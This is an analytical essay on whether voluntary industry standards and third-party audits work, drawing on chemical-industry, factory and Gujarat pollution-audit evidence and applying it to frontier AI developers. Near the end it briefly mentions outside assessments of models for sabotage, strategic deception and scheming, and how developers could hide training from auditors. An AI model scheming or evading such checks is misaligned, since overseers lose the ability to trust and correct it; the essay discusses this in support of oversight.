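Suppose there are five developers, and each has a 2% chance a year of causing a disaster through its own carelessness, such as losing control of a model during training. The standard cuts this to 0.5%. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is:

- 9.6% if nobody joins
- 3.9% if four join
- 2.5% if all five join

If four out of five developers join, the standard delivers about four-fifths of its possible benefit, although the developer that stays out then accounts for roughly half of the remaining danger. For this kind of risk, a standard is well worth having even if not every developer joins.

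Misuse is different, because the attacker chooses the model. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon has no reason to struggle with four well-guarded models when a fifth, from a company outside the consortium, will answer. If the outsider's model is as capable as the others, the members' safeguards achieve very little against a determined attacker. If it is six months behind, the safeguards delay the attacker by about six months, which defenders can use to patch software or prepare other protections. An outsider that releases its model's weights is worse, because it can't withdraw the model if it later joins.

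How long members stay also depends on how far they lead the outsider. Companies with a six-month lead can tolerate a standard that delays each release by a month. If the outsider is level with them, the delay could put it ahead every time, and C then includes the customers that members lose while they wait. The companies that stayed out of Responsible Care were mostly small, but those that stay out of an AI consortium could include Meta or xAI, which can afford to compete at the frontier.

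Members have few ways to force an outsider to join. Antitrust law generally prevents competitors from agreeing to boycott a rival, as Lenox points out. Members could instead make their promises conditional, as many treaties do by taking effect only after a certain number of countries ratify them. A rule that required long delays before release might apply only once every developer above some level of capability had signed, while less burdensome rules on testing and reporting applied at once. No company would fall behind by being the first to agree to a delay. But the last developer to sign would have a strong bargaining position, since it could hold up the rule for everyone.

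## Whether membership changes what companies do

Comparing companies that joined a regime with those that stayed out can mislead us about whether it works. Suppose the members of a pollution programme released 100 tonnes of a chemical in the year they joined and 80 tonnes five years later, while non-members went from 60 tonnes to 45. The programme's supporters could credit it with a cut of 20 tonnes, and its critics could object that members still release nearly twice as much as non-members. Neither figure measures the programme's effect, because members polluted more before it existed and both groups' releases were falling.

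Comparing the changes in pollution is better. Members cut theirs by 20% and non-members by 25%, so the programme appears to have done no good, assuming both groups would have improved at the same rate without it. If members had older plants that cost more to clean up, they might have cut less than 20% without the programme.

Companies that join a voluntary body may already differ from those that don't. Assigning membership by lottery would solve this problem, but voluntary bodies do not recruit that way, so researchers have had to look for substitutes. The American chemical industry is an unusually good source of data because, since 1987, its larger plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the government, whether or not their owners belong to a voluntary programme. Researchers can therefore compare the emissions of members and non-members.

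### Responsible Care on paper

The chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989, after the Bhopal disaster and a long decline in public trust. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. Three codes dealt with running a plant: pollution prevention, process safety, and employee health and safety. The others covered emergency planning with local communities, distribution, and the safe use and disposal of products after sale. All six set process requirements. The pollution code required companies to keep reducing their waste and releases but did not specify by how much, so a company could comply by phasing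 out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

Members assessed themselves each year, and the chief executive signed the assessment. The association said it would expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it only contacted slow members and offered help. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

Membership could still have led companies to pollute less. Chief executives might have shamed a lagging company in a closed meeting, and engineers might have shared methods that cut both costs and pollution. But a company could also have joined, benefited from the better reputation, and put less effort into reducing its pollution.

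### What happened to members' emissions

King and Lenox tested these possibilities with emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. The programme included 130 of the companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996. These members were large companies and owned about a third of the plants.

To compare companies fairly, King and Lenox first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each narrow branch of the industry, and measured how far each plant was above or below that amount. They combined the plants' results into a score for each company and tracked how it changed each year.

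They also adjusted for the company's starting emissions, its size, how polluting its branches of the industry were, how much of its business was in chemicals, and how well known it was. To measure fame, they asked business students which companies and brands they recognised.

Large, well-known companies that concentrated on chemicals were more likely to be members, as one would expect, since they had the most reputation to lose. Companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were also more likely to be members. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, roughly a tenth of the normal variation in companies' yearly changes, but larger than chance would easily explain.

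King and Lenox then compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between companies that the data missed. Members still seemed to improve more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This test is stricter but less able to detect an effect, because companies that belonged throughout have no period outside the programme for comparison, leaving only the few that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox describe the claim that members improved less as "weakly supported". They are more confident that members did not improve faster, despite the programme's promise that they would.

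Compared with the years before the launch, non-members' yearly rate of improvement in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by only about 2. This gap remained when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time. They suggest that Responsible Care may have had more effect on companies outside it, by drawing campaigners' attention to them. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which may explain part of the change. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions even if the programme had caused none of them.

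The study has other limits. Its main models explain less than a tenth of the variation in companies' improvement, partly because emissions tend to fall suddenly when a plant installs new equipment. Members may have reported their emissions more scrupulously, which would make them look dirtier than they were. Emissions are also a poor measure of performance under five of the six codes, since a company could have become much better at handling emergencies without releasing less solvent.

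### Separating the effect of joining from the reasons for joining

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that selection could bias the comparison in either direction. The programme would look less effective than it is if companies that find pollution hard to cut join to learn from others, and more effective if companies join when they were about to cut pollution anyway. They also distrust some of the figures King and Lenox used to estimate plants' output, because plants may have filled in the government's form incorrectly. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth should have entered 0.8, but it might have entered 8 or 80.

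Their solution relies on the fact that whole companies join, while pollution comes from individual plants. Suppose regulators in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Dow has to spend that money anyway, so joining Responsible Care adds less cost and becomes more likely. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana enters the programme too, although nothing else has changed there. Economists call the pressure in New Jersey an *instrumental variable*, which is something that affects who joins but can affect the outcome only through joining. Researchers can estimate the programme's own effect by comparing plants that such outside factors brought in with similar plants that stayed out.

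An early version of the study shows how much selection can matter. It measures toxic air pollution per employee at 2,735 plants. Pollution at members' plants appeared to be about 20% higher without the instruments, but only 3% to 5% higher with them, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the apparent harm was therefore a selection effect. In the main model, the plausible range ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase.

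Gamper-Rabindran and Finger reported a worse result in the version they published in 2013, which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that toxicity-weighted pollution was 15.9% higher at members' plants than at comparable plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample cut their pollution by about 4% a year on average, so joining would have cancelled three to four years of progress.

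The change between versions is a reason not to rely on the exact figure, but neither version found that joining made members' plants cleaner on average. The method also assumes that plants owned by the same company do not learn from each other. If Dow's engineers developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and took it to Louisiana, the improvement would be wrongly attributed to Responsible Care. That error would make the programme look better than it was, so it cannot explain a result this unfavourable.

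A programme can plausibly increase pollution if membership reduces the pressure on companies. Campaigners and regulators may scrutinise members less, and managers may spend the money on something other than cutting pollution. In the programme's early version, pollution increased more at plants that had been relatively clean, while some of the dirtiest plants may have improved. But only about 1% of members' plants showed a clear reduction.

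### When outside auditors arrived

These results come from years in which members checked themselves. In 2002, the trade association announced that auditors would check them instead. According to a conference paper by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, the new system began in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007. Accredited firms visited each member's headquarters and some of its plants, and members had to renew their certificates every three years.

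The rule applied to every member at about the same time, so companies could not wait to be audited until they were ready. Researchers could therefore compare how members and non-members changed after 2005, as in the 100-tonne example. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) made this comparison in a journal article of the same name, using 1996–2010 data on 821 plants. They added instrumental variables because companies still chose whether to belong. They found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions, and this held under several sets of assumptions.

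Accidents might be a fairer test than emissions, since a good management system should catch problems, such as a faulty valve, that don't appear in emissions reports. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison for 1,136 facilities belonging to 566 companies. Mandatory certification had no statistically significant effect on how likely or severe accidents were.

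Certification may still have had an effect, because accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed it. Suppose 2% of plants have a serious accident each year, and the study's 10,315 yearly observations divide evenly into four groups, members and non-members before and after certification. Even if certification halved members' accidents, the study would have roughly an even chance of missing the effect. Detecting an effect in frontier AI would be much harder, with perhaps a dozen companies to compare and, hopefully, no catastrophes to count.

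Certification may also have come too late to change much, because by 2002 the law already required 75% of the activities in the original programme, up from 13% in 1988. Auditors certified only that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, not that it had reached a particular level of emissions, and they may sometimes have been too lenient.

### The best case for certification

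Studies of ISO 14001 are more encouraging. It is an international standard for environmental management and an older relative of the ISO/IEC 42001 standard for AI. Facilities seek certification voluntarily, and outside auditors inspect their management systems. In a review of the research, Vidovic and colleagues single out two studies for comparing certified and uncertified facilities systematically over time. One is by Potoski and Prakash, the political scientists who applied the club model to environmental programmes, and the other is by Michael Toffel. Using different methods, both studies found that certified facilities reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones. A third study, by Michael Russo, found that emissions fell further the longer a facility had been certified.

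Not all the research agrees. Andrew King, who also worked on the Responsible Care study, and his colleagues found no link between ISO 14001 certification and lower emissions. Several older studies that favoured certification relied on questionnaires. One included no uncertified facilities for comparison, and two others probably surveyed the managers who had decided to get certified, who were unlikely to judge their own decision a mistake.

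Strangely, ISO 14001 seems to have worked, while Responsible Care's certification, which copied much of it, did not. One possible reason is that managers who seek a certificate voluntarily are often already planning to improve. An audit may help them carry out the plan, but it does less at a company whose trade association requires one. If so, certification works best for the companies that need it least. Another possibility is that the favourable studies did not fully remove the selection effect. Either way, those studies are the best statistical evidence here that outside audits can improve conduct even when the standard sets no numerical limits.

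Joseph Rees, who studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, concluded that this industry body had greatly reduced the risk of accidents at American nuclear plants. King and Lenox note that it had fewer members than Responsible Care, that those members competed less with each other, and that a government regulator backed it. An AI consortium would also have few members, but they compete fiercely.

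### Scores on the White House commitments

AI has no equivalent of the chemical industry's emissions reports. The closest thing is a scorecard of what companies have disclosed. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company scored a point for each indicator that its own publications showed it had met. Two researchers scored each company separately and disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 initial judgements, mainly because the commitments were vague about, for example, what counts as "protecting children". The whole team then settled the disagreements.

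The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17% in the paper's summary and 23% in its results. The two figures differ because one gives Palantir no points and the other gives it full marks. A low score here may partly reflect secrecy, since a company with good security has reasons not to describe it.

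The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. This table compares their average scores on each commitment with those of the other ten companies:

| Commitment | Forum members | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI content | 100% | 88% |
| Sharing information on risks | 83% | 35% |
| Public reporting | 81% | 54% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 75% | 10% |
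| Research on risks to society | 75% | 43% |
| Testing models by attacking them | 67% | 17% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 50% | 27% |
| Protecting model weights | 44% | 0% or 10% |
| All 30 indicators | 74% | 41% |

The Forum may help make its members more careful, since its technical reports aim partly to show companies how to keep such commitments, but the gap in scores doesn't establish that it does. A small part of the gap comes from the scoring itself, because companies earned one of the 30 points largely by belonging to the Forum. Without that point, the gap of about 34 percentage points would shrink by about 3.

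The larger problem is that Forum members were unusual before they joined. They were building the most advanced models, and the White House had written its commitments with such companies in mind. Attacking a model to find its weaknesses is a more natural task for OpenAI than for Salesforce, which mostly sells business software. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the July signers' practices already suited the commitments better.

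Inflection's record probably does little to separate the two explanations. The company signed in July 2023 with the leading developers but never joined the Forum, and it scored only 37%. It should have done better if early signing were in itself a sign of good practice, but Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024, which is a simpler explanation for the low score than the lack of Forum membership.

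The scorecard describes companies only as they were on 31 December 2024, two years ago, so it cannot show whether any of them changed. Scores from before May 2024 would at least have shown whether Amazon and Meta improved after joining the Forum that month. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies publicly report what they have done, including what they would not have done without the commitment.

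The planned Standards Authority has not launched yet, so researchers could still record a baseline by scoring the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index now, then score them again in two years. If each of the Authority's three founders improved more than all six other developers, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 84. The result would not show whether the founders had already planned to improve.

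### What became of the Seoul promises

Sixteen companies originally joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework explaining its own risk limits and how it would respond if a model reached them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes a further promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company could not keep the risks below those limits. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) gives the publication deadline as the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025.

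Twelve of the twenty companies published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that did not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung published related material that fell short of what they had promised.

The pledge cannot explain all twelve. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the summit. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline. This timing is fairly good evidence that the pledge changed what those three did, or at least when they did it. It is hard for a company to break a public promise unnoticed when the promise has a deadline and requires a visible product.

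Progress stopped after the deadline. Twelve companies had published frameworks by May 2025, and the count was still twelve that December. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had still not published one. Mistral nevertheless signed another pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, in November 2026.

Publishing a framework is also a modest achievement if it commits the company to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the third-ranked framework, by the Emirati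 company G42. Still, a company that copied the best existing passage on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have promised far more by using commitments that others had already published.

Many of the frameworks say that a company "may consider" a step or will take it "as appropriate". Outsiders can hardly show that a company has broken such a promise, but firmer wording makes this easier. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual report on the model. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's hacking abilities also exceeded limits in an earlier draft of the framework. The final version, published in August, omitted those limits.

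Most of the evidence that companies follow their frameworks comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they had put most of their policies and safeguards into operation. These are self-reports, like Responsible Care's annual self-assessments. They may well be accurate, but the institute had no way to verify them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) names two companies, Anthropic and G42, that had promised to commission outside checks of whether they were following their frameworks.

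Companies can also change what they have promised. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Some revision is sensible, because a limit set for a 2023 model may be useless for a 2026 one. But the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a dangerous limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A company that rewrites its framework before reaching the limit has not technically broken a promise, so a count of broken promises would leave out these changes.

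## Why certificates can mislead

Outside auditors could check whether AI developers keep the promises in their frameworks. The value of the auditors' certificates would depend mainly on how often companies that break the standard pass anyway.

Suppose 100 companies apply for a certificate and 60 of them comply with the standard. The auditors pass 95% of the compliant companies, or 57. If they also pass 10% of the 40 violators, 4 violators get a certificate, and a customer who picks a certified company can be 93% confident that it complies (57 out of 61). If they pass 70% of the violators, 28 violators get one, and the customer's confidence falls to 67% (57 out of 85), compared with 60% without any audit.

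The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which here gives the probability that a company complies, given that it passed:

P(complies | passes) = *ct* / (*ct* + (1 − *c*)*f*)

*c* is the share of applicants that comply, *t* is the share of compliant companies that pass, and *f*, the false-pass rate, is the share of violators that pass. With *t* at 95%, the results are:

| False-pass rate | Confidence after a pass, if 60% of applicants comply | Confidence after a pass, if 30% comply |
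|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 80% |
| 40% | 78% | 50% |
| 70% | 67% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 30% |

If a scheme attracts companies with something to hide, as Responsible Care did, a smaller share of applicants comply, and a pass from the same auditors is weaker evidence of compliance. At a false-pass rate of 95%, violators pass as often as compliant companies, so the certificate is no evidence of compliance. If the auditors in the 70% example passed every compliant company, the customer's confidence would rise only from 67% to 68%.

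Outsiders rarely know the false-pass rate. They may see that 85% of applicants pass, but either lenient auditors or well-behaved applicants could produce that figure. Someone has to repeat the audits to find out which.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times and measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. The rules already included some popular safeguards. Auditors had to renew their approval every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row.

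Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all thought the audits unreliable. A plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. This was less than the measurements cost, so auditors had probably skipped some of them.

With the regulator's help, the researchers changed the system in 2009 and 2010 for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The new system had four parts:

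- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

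The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges made surprise visits to some of those plants too, which let the researchers compare audit reports with independent readings in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the colleges' readings exceeded it. Most of the reported figures were just below the limit, where they would satisfy the regulator without looking too good to be true. Across all pollutants, the two systems compare as follows:

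| | Plant hires the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| False-pass rate | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a reported pass was true | 66% | 92% |

The last two rows are based on the assumption that auditors never failed a reading that was really within the limit. Their figures are very close to the 67% and 93% in the invented example.

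Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms reported more violations at plants that had not hired them. Gujarat's problem was therefore more the terms on which plants hired auditors than a shortage of honest ones.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. But this evidence is weaker than the main comparison because every auditor in the reformed system became eligible for the bonus at the same time.

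About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants in the reformed system than at plants in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The fall was clearer for water than for air. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

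The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished if audits were accurate. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour where a powerful regulator was likely to act on them. This may partly explain why Responsible Care's certification, which had no such regulator behind it, had no detectable effect on emissions or accidents.

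### Who does the audit

Auditors can also miss violations that they would willingly report. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) compares audits of the same factory over time, using 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009 and recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

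Audit teams recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer did, and 4% fewer when one of the auditors had inspected the factory before. A returning auditor may be on friendly terms with the managers or look in the same places as last time.

Training helped audit teams find violations. Teams recorded about 2% more for each additional course their best-trained member had taken, whereas a postgraduate degree made no detectable difference. More experienced teams also recorded more violations, although each extra year of experience added less. All-female teams recorded 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams 7% more. Auditors told the researchers that factory workers, who are mostly women, talk more openly to other women, but the study did not test this explanation.

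Short and colleagues counted only the violations that auditors recorded, so some teams may have reported more because they were stricter, rather than more observant. The auditing company is unlikely to have caused the differences by deliberately sending strict teams to bad factories, because it assigned staff mainly by language and availability.

The effect of who paid is much smaller than the change in Gujarat. In this sample, buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid had less opportunity to shop around for a lenient auditor. If that explains the difference, who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays.

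Finding more violations is useful only if someone fixes them. In a separate study of thousands of audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that factories improved more when auditors were highly trained or the monitoring programme took a cooperative approach, especially when both were true.

### A certified factory in Karachi

In September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed at least 262 people. Survivors described locked emergency exits and barred windows. Three weeks before the fire, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a respected standard for safety, wages and working hours, according to The New York Times' *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned* (2012).

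Social Accountability International, a nonprofit in New York, wrote the standard for that certificate, and its compliance arm accredited the assessors. One assessor, the Italian company RINA, relied on a Pakistani firm, RI&CA, for the inspection. Industry officials told The New York Times that RINA had never sent its own employees to Karachi.

Abdulrauf Shaikh, an inspector working for a European clothing company, visited the factory in 2010, 2011 and July 2012, and found a locked fire exit each time. Managers also showed him forms that workers had supposedly signed to confirm their safety training, but the workers said they had neither had the training nor signed the forms. A supervisor recalled that managers put up first-aid boxes before inspectors came and put them away afterwards.

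Managers evidently had notice of some visits, though it is not clear whether they knew when RI&CA would come. On a scheduled visit, an auditor may see a door that managers unlocked that morning and will lock again in the evening. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi* quotes a buyer who said an independent auditor had checked the factory four times, until no fire-safety problems were left. The last of those audits was in December 2011, seven months before Shaikh's final visit.

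The assessors also had a financial reason to be lenient. Pakistan's government offered factories up to 400,000 rupees, about $4,100, towards an SA8000 inspection, but paid the full amount only if the factory passed. In 2011 Social Accountability International advised the three firms certifying factories in Pakistan to stop accepting this money unless they could show they were impartial. Two stopped, but RINA's partner continued. Its inspections led to 118 certificates in about five years, while Bureau Veritas, a larger firm, issued 46 in twice that time.

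A team of English monitors had already passed on their concerns about RI&CA. According to Social Accountability International's *Q & A*, the accreditor stepped up its oversight but took no further action, and it did not learn that Ali Enterprises had a certificate until the day after the fire. That December, the accreditor barred RINA from issuing SA8000 certificates in Pakistan.

RINA denied wrongdoing and argued that it had followed the accreditation rules, according to an OECD summary of a complaint by survivors and labour groups. If so, an assessor could follow the rules and still certify a factory with locked exits. Mediation produced a settlement in 2019, but RINA refused to sign it. The agreement would have led to payments to victims' families and obliged RINA to improve its auditing, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*.

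The campaign's *We go as far as brands want us to go* lists other disasters at factories that auditors had declared safe, including the collapse of Rana Plaza in Bangladesh, which killed about 1,100 people. Such lists show that false passes can be deadly, but not how common false passes are, because they leave out the certified factories where nothing went wrong.

### When the auditor is not allowed to know

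An honest, well-trained auditor can still give a false pass if the company has to keep the relevant facts secret. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), which deals with online censorship and surveillance, ran into this problem. Its members are internet companies, human rights groups, academics and investors. Outside assessors review how well the companies keep their commitments.

The first such reviews of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were under way in 2013 when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of the US National Security Agency's surveillance. That October, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had belonged to GNI since its launch in 2008, resigned. EFF said it could no longer sign joint statements because the government had blocked the companies from sharing crucial information about how it had interfered with their security. Techdirt's *EFF Quits Global Network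 Initiative* (2013) quotes EFF as saying it did not think that "audits of corporate practice, no matter how independent" would uncover the results of secret government action.

GNI published the full assessment report in January 2014, and its board found all three companies compliant. Human Rights First praised the reviews as credible and independent, but it had championed independent assessment when GNI was set up. The reviews may well have been accurate about what the assessors could see, such as a company's procedures for handling ordinary police requests. On the secret programmes, the assessors could not distinguish a company that had resisted from one that had given in. Both would pass, as in the bottom row of the first table, so an outsider would learn nothing from the result.

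Another member, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, left the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2016. In *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016), the center said it had spent the previous year urging GNI to become stronger. MSI Integrity judged the methods of detecting abuses at 40 bodies, including GNI and Social Accountability International, to be generally inadequate.

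A frontier AI developer that works with an intelligence agency could face similar restrictions. An assessor could at least list the questions it was not allowed to ask, so that readers would not mistake a missing result for a pass.

### What more independent audits would cost

Frontier developers are now hiring auditors to meet the White House's 31 December deadline. If they choose and pay those auditors themselves, they will have the same arrangement as Gujarat's plants did before the reform.

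Assigning auditors at random would stop a developer from shopping around for one, but a voluntary body would have to persuade its members to give up choosing their own. The regulator in Gujarat could impose random assignment. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* notes that the regulator approved the changes and was part of the study team. Duflo and colleagues knew of no other audit market in which companies did not hire their own auditors.

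Frontier AI also has few qualified assessors, and they are not interchangeable. A specialist in biological weapons may know little about hacking, and a developer could reasonably object to an assessor that also works for a rival. One compromise would be to list four suitable assessors, let the developer strike one, and pick at random from the other three. Learning a developer's systems takes time, so an assignment might have to last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complicated audits.

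When fees are pooled, an assessor doesn't lose income by failing a company, but it does depend on whoever controls the pool. The planned Standards Authority would have this problem if its founders set the auditors' fees. The fees must also be high enough to cover proper work. Gujarat's central fund paid auditors nearly twice the average of 24,000 rupees that plants in the comparison group reported paying. Duflo and colleagues put the total cost of the reform, including some of the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, at about $1,300 per plant, and tentatively valued the benefits at $7,300.

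Unannounced checks can target either the company or its auditor. In Short and colleagues' study, surprise audits turned up only 0.2 more violations than scheduled ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In Gujarat, plants in both groups knew when their auditors were coming. The surprise visits tested the auditors' readings, and reporting became much more honest. A consortium that can afford only one kind of check should probably repeat some of its auditors' work. That would require a second team with the same skills and access to secret models, and developers may resist giving that access on security grounds. The second team could also start colluding with the first, and the two years in Gujarat were too short to rule that out.

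Rotating auditors brings in people who have not made friends with the managers or grown used to the site. It also loses knowledge of the site, and several auditing managers told Short and colleagues that returning staff work faster. Replacing individual auditors while keeping the firm would preserve some of that knowledge. California's greenhouse gas rules go further and require companies to change their verification firm every six years. Rotation did not ensure honest audits in Gujarat, because a plant that had to change auditors could pick another lenient one.

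All of these measures work better if a bad auditor can lose its accreditation. In the United States, a 2002 law created a nonprofit that decides who may audit public companies, investigates those auditors and sets fines. In Gujarat and Karachi, the power to remove an auditor existed but was not enough to deter bad audits. Removing one would be especially awkward in frontier AI. If only four firms were qualified, expelling one would leave three and cast doubt on every certificate the expelled firm had issued. RINA resisted calls to withdraw all its SA8000 certificates in Pakistan even after the fire.

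An accreditor could impose a smaller penalty more often. Under Gujarat's bonus scheme, an auditor who fell from the most accurate half to the least accurate quarter lost a third of the fee for each audit but could keep working.

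## What outside assessors of frontier AI developers can see and publish

Private contracts mostly determine how much outside assessors of frontier AI developers can see and publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers usually negotiate separate terms with each assessor and that the public rarely sees those terms. Developers can also strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

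### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion from very different evidence. One assessor may have had two weeks of access to a finished model, while another spent months reading internal records and interviewing staff. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the assessor examines | What readers must take on trust | Status in January 2026 |
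|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, for a limited time | Much of what the company says about the system and itself | Best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less of the company's word, but still that its records are genuine and complete | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions, though serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
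| AAL-4 | The same range, with checks that work even if the company is lying | Nothing large enough to change the conclusion | Not yet feasible |

A developer might claim that its safeguards stop people from using a model to make a biological weapon. At AAL-1, an assessor could attack the safeguards and report how often they failed, but would largely take the developer's word that customers will get the model and safeguards that were tested. At AAL-2, the assessor could check that claim against release records and interviews, and ask about less protected versions that employees use.

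Ruling out deception is much harder, because a company could secretly train a model on computers the assessor doesn't know about. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a developer allocates its computing power. This would help, because if the known projects account for nearly all of it, little is left for a hidden one. But the assessor would also have to verify those records. They recommend research and trial audits to make the top two levels practical.

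The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for every developer whose models are within a year of the state of the art. Some of its contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess developers and would benefit from more demand for audits. The scale is still useful because having to state a level also makes an assessor disclose what nobody checked.

Even a thorough audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to come with a list of the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

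### From testing models to working inside companies

Outside assessment of frontier AI began with tests of particular models. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outsiders early versions of its models and let them choose their own methods for studying a specific danger. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that assessors of its o3 model had received both early versions and final candidates. OpenAI reported their findings in its own publications "where possible and relevant", so it decided which findings to include. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a similar assessment of GPT-5.6 in July 2026, which covered sabotage, strategic deception and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal its developer did not intend.

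METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that assessed four companies as well as their models. The companies let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, and they explained how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each company a private report and got its approval for any non-public information before publishing a joint report. A company could drop out without METR disclosing it. This probably made it easier to recruit participants for a first attempt, but readers can't tell whether a company with worse results left.

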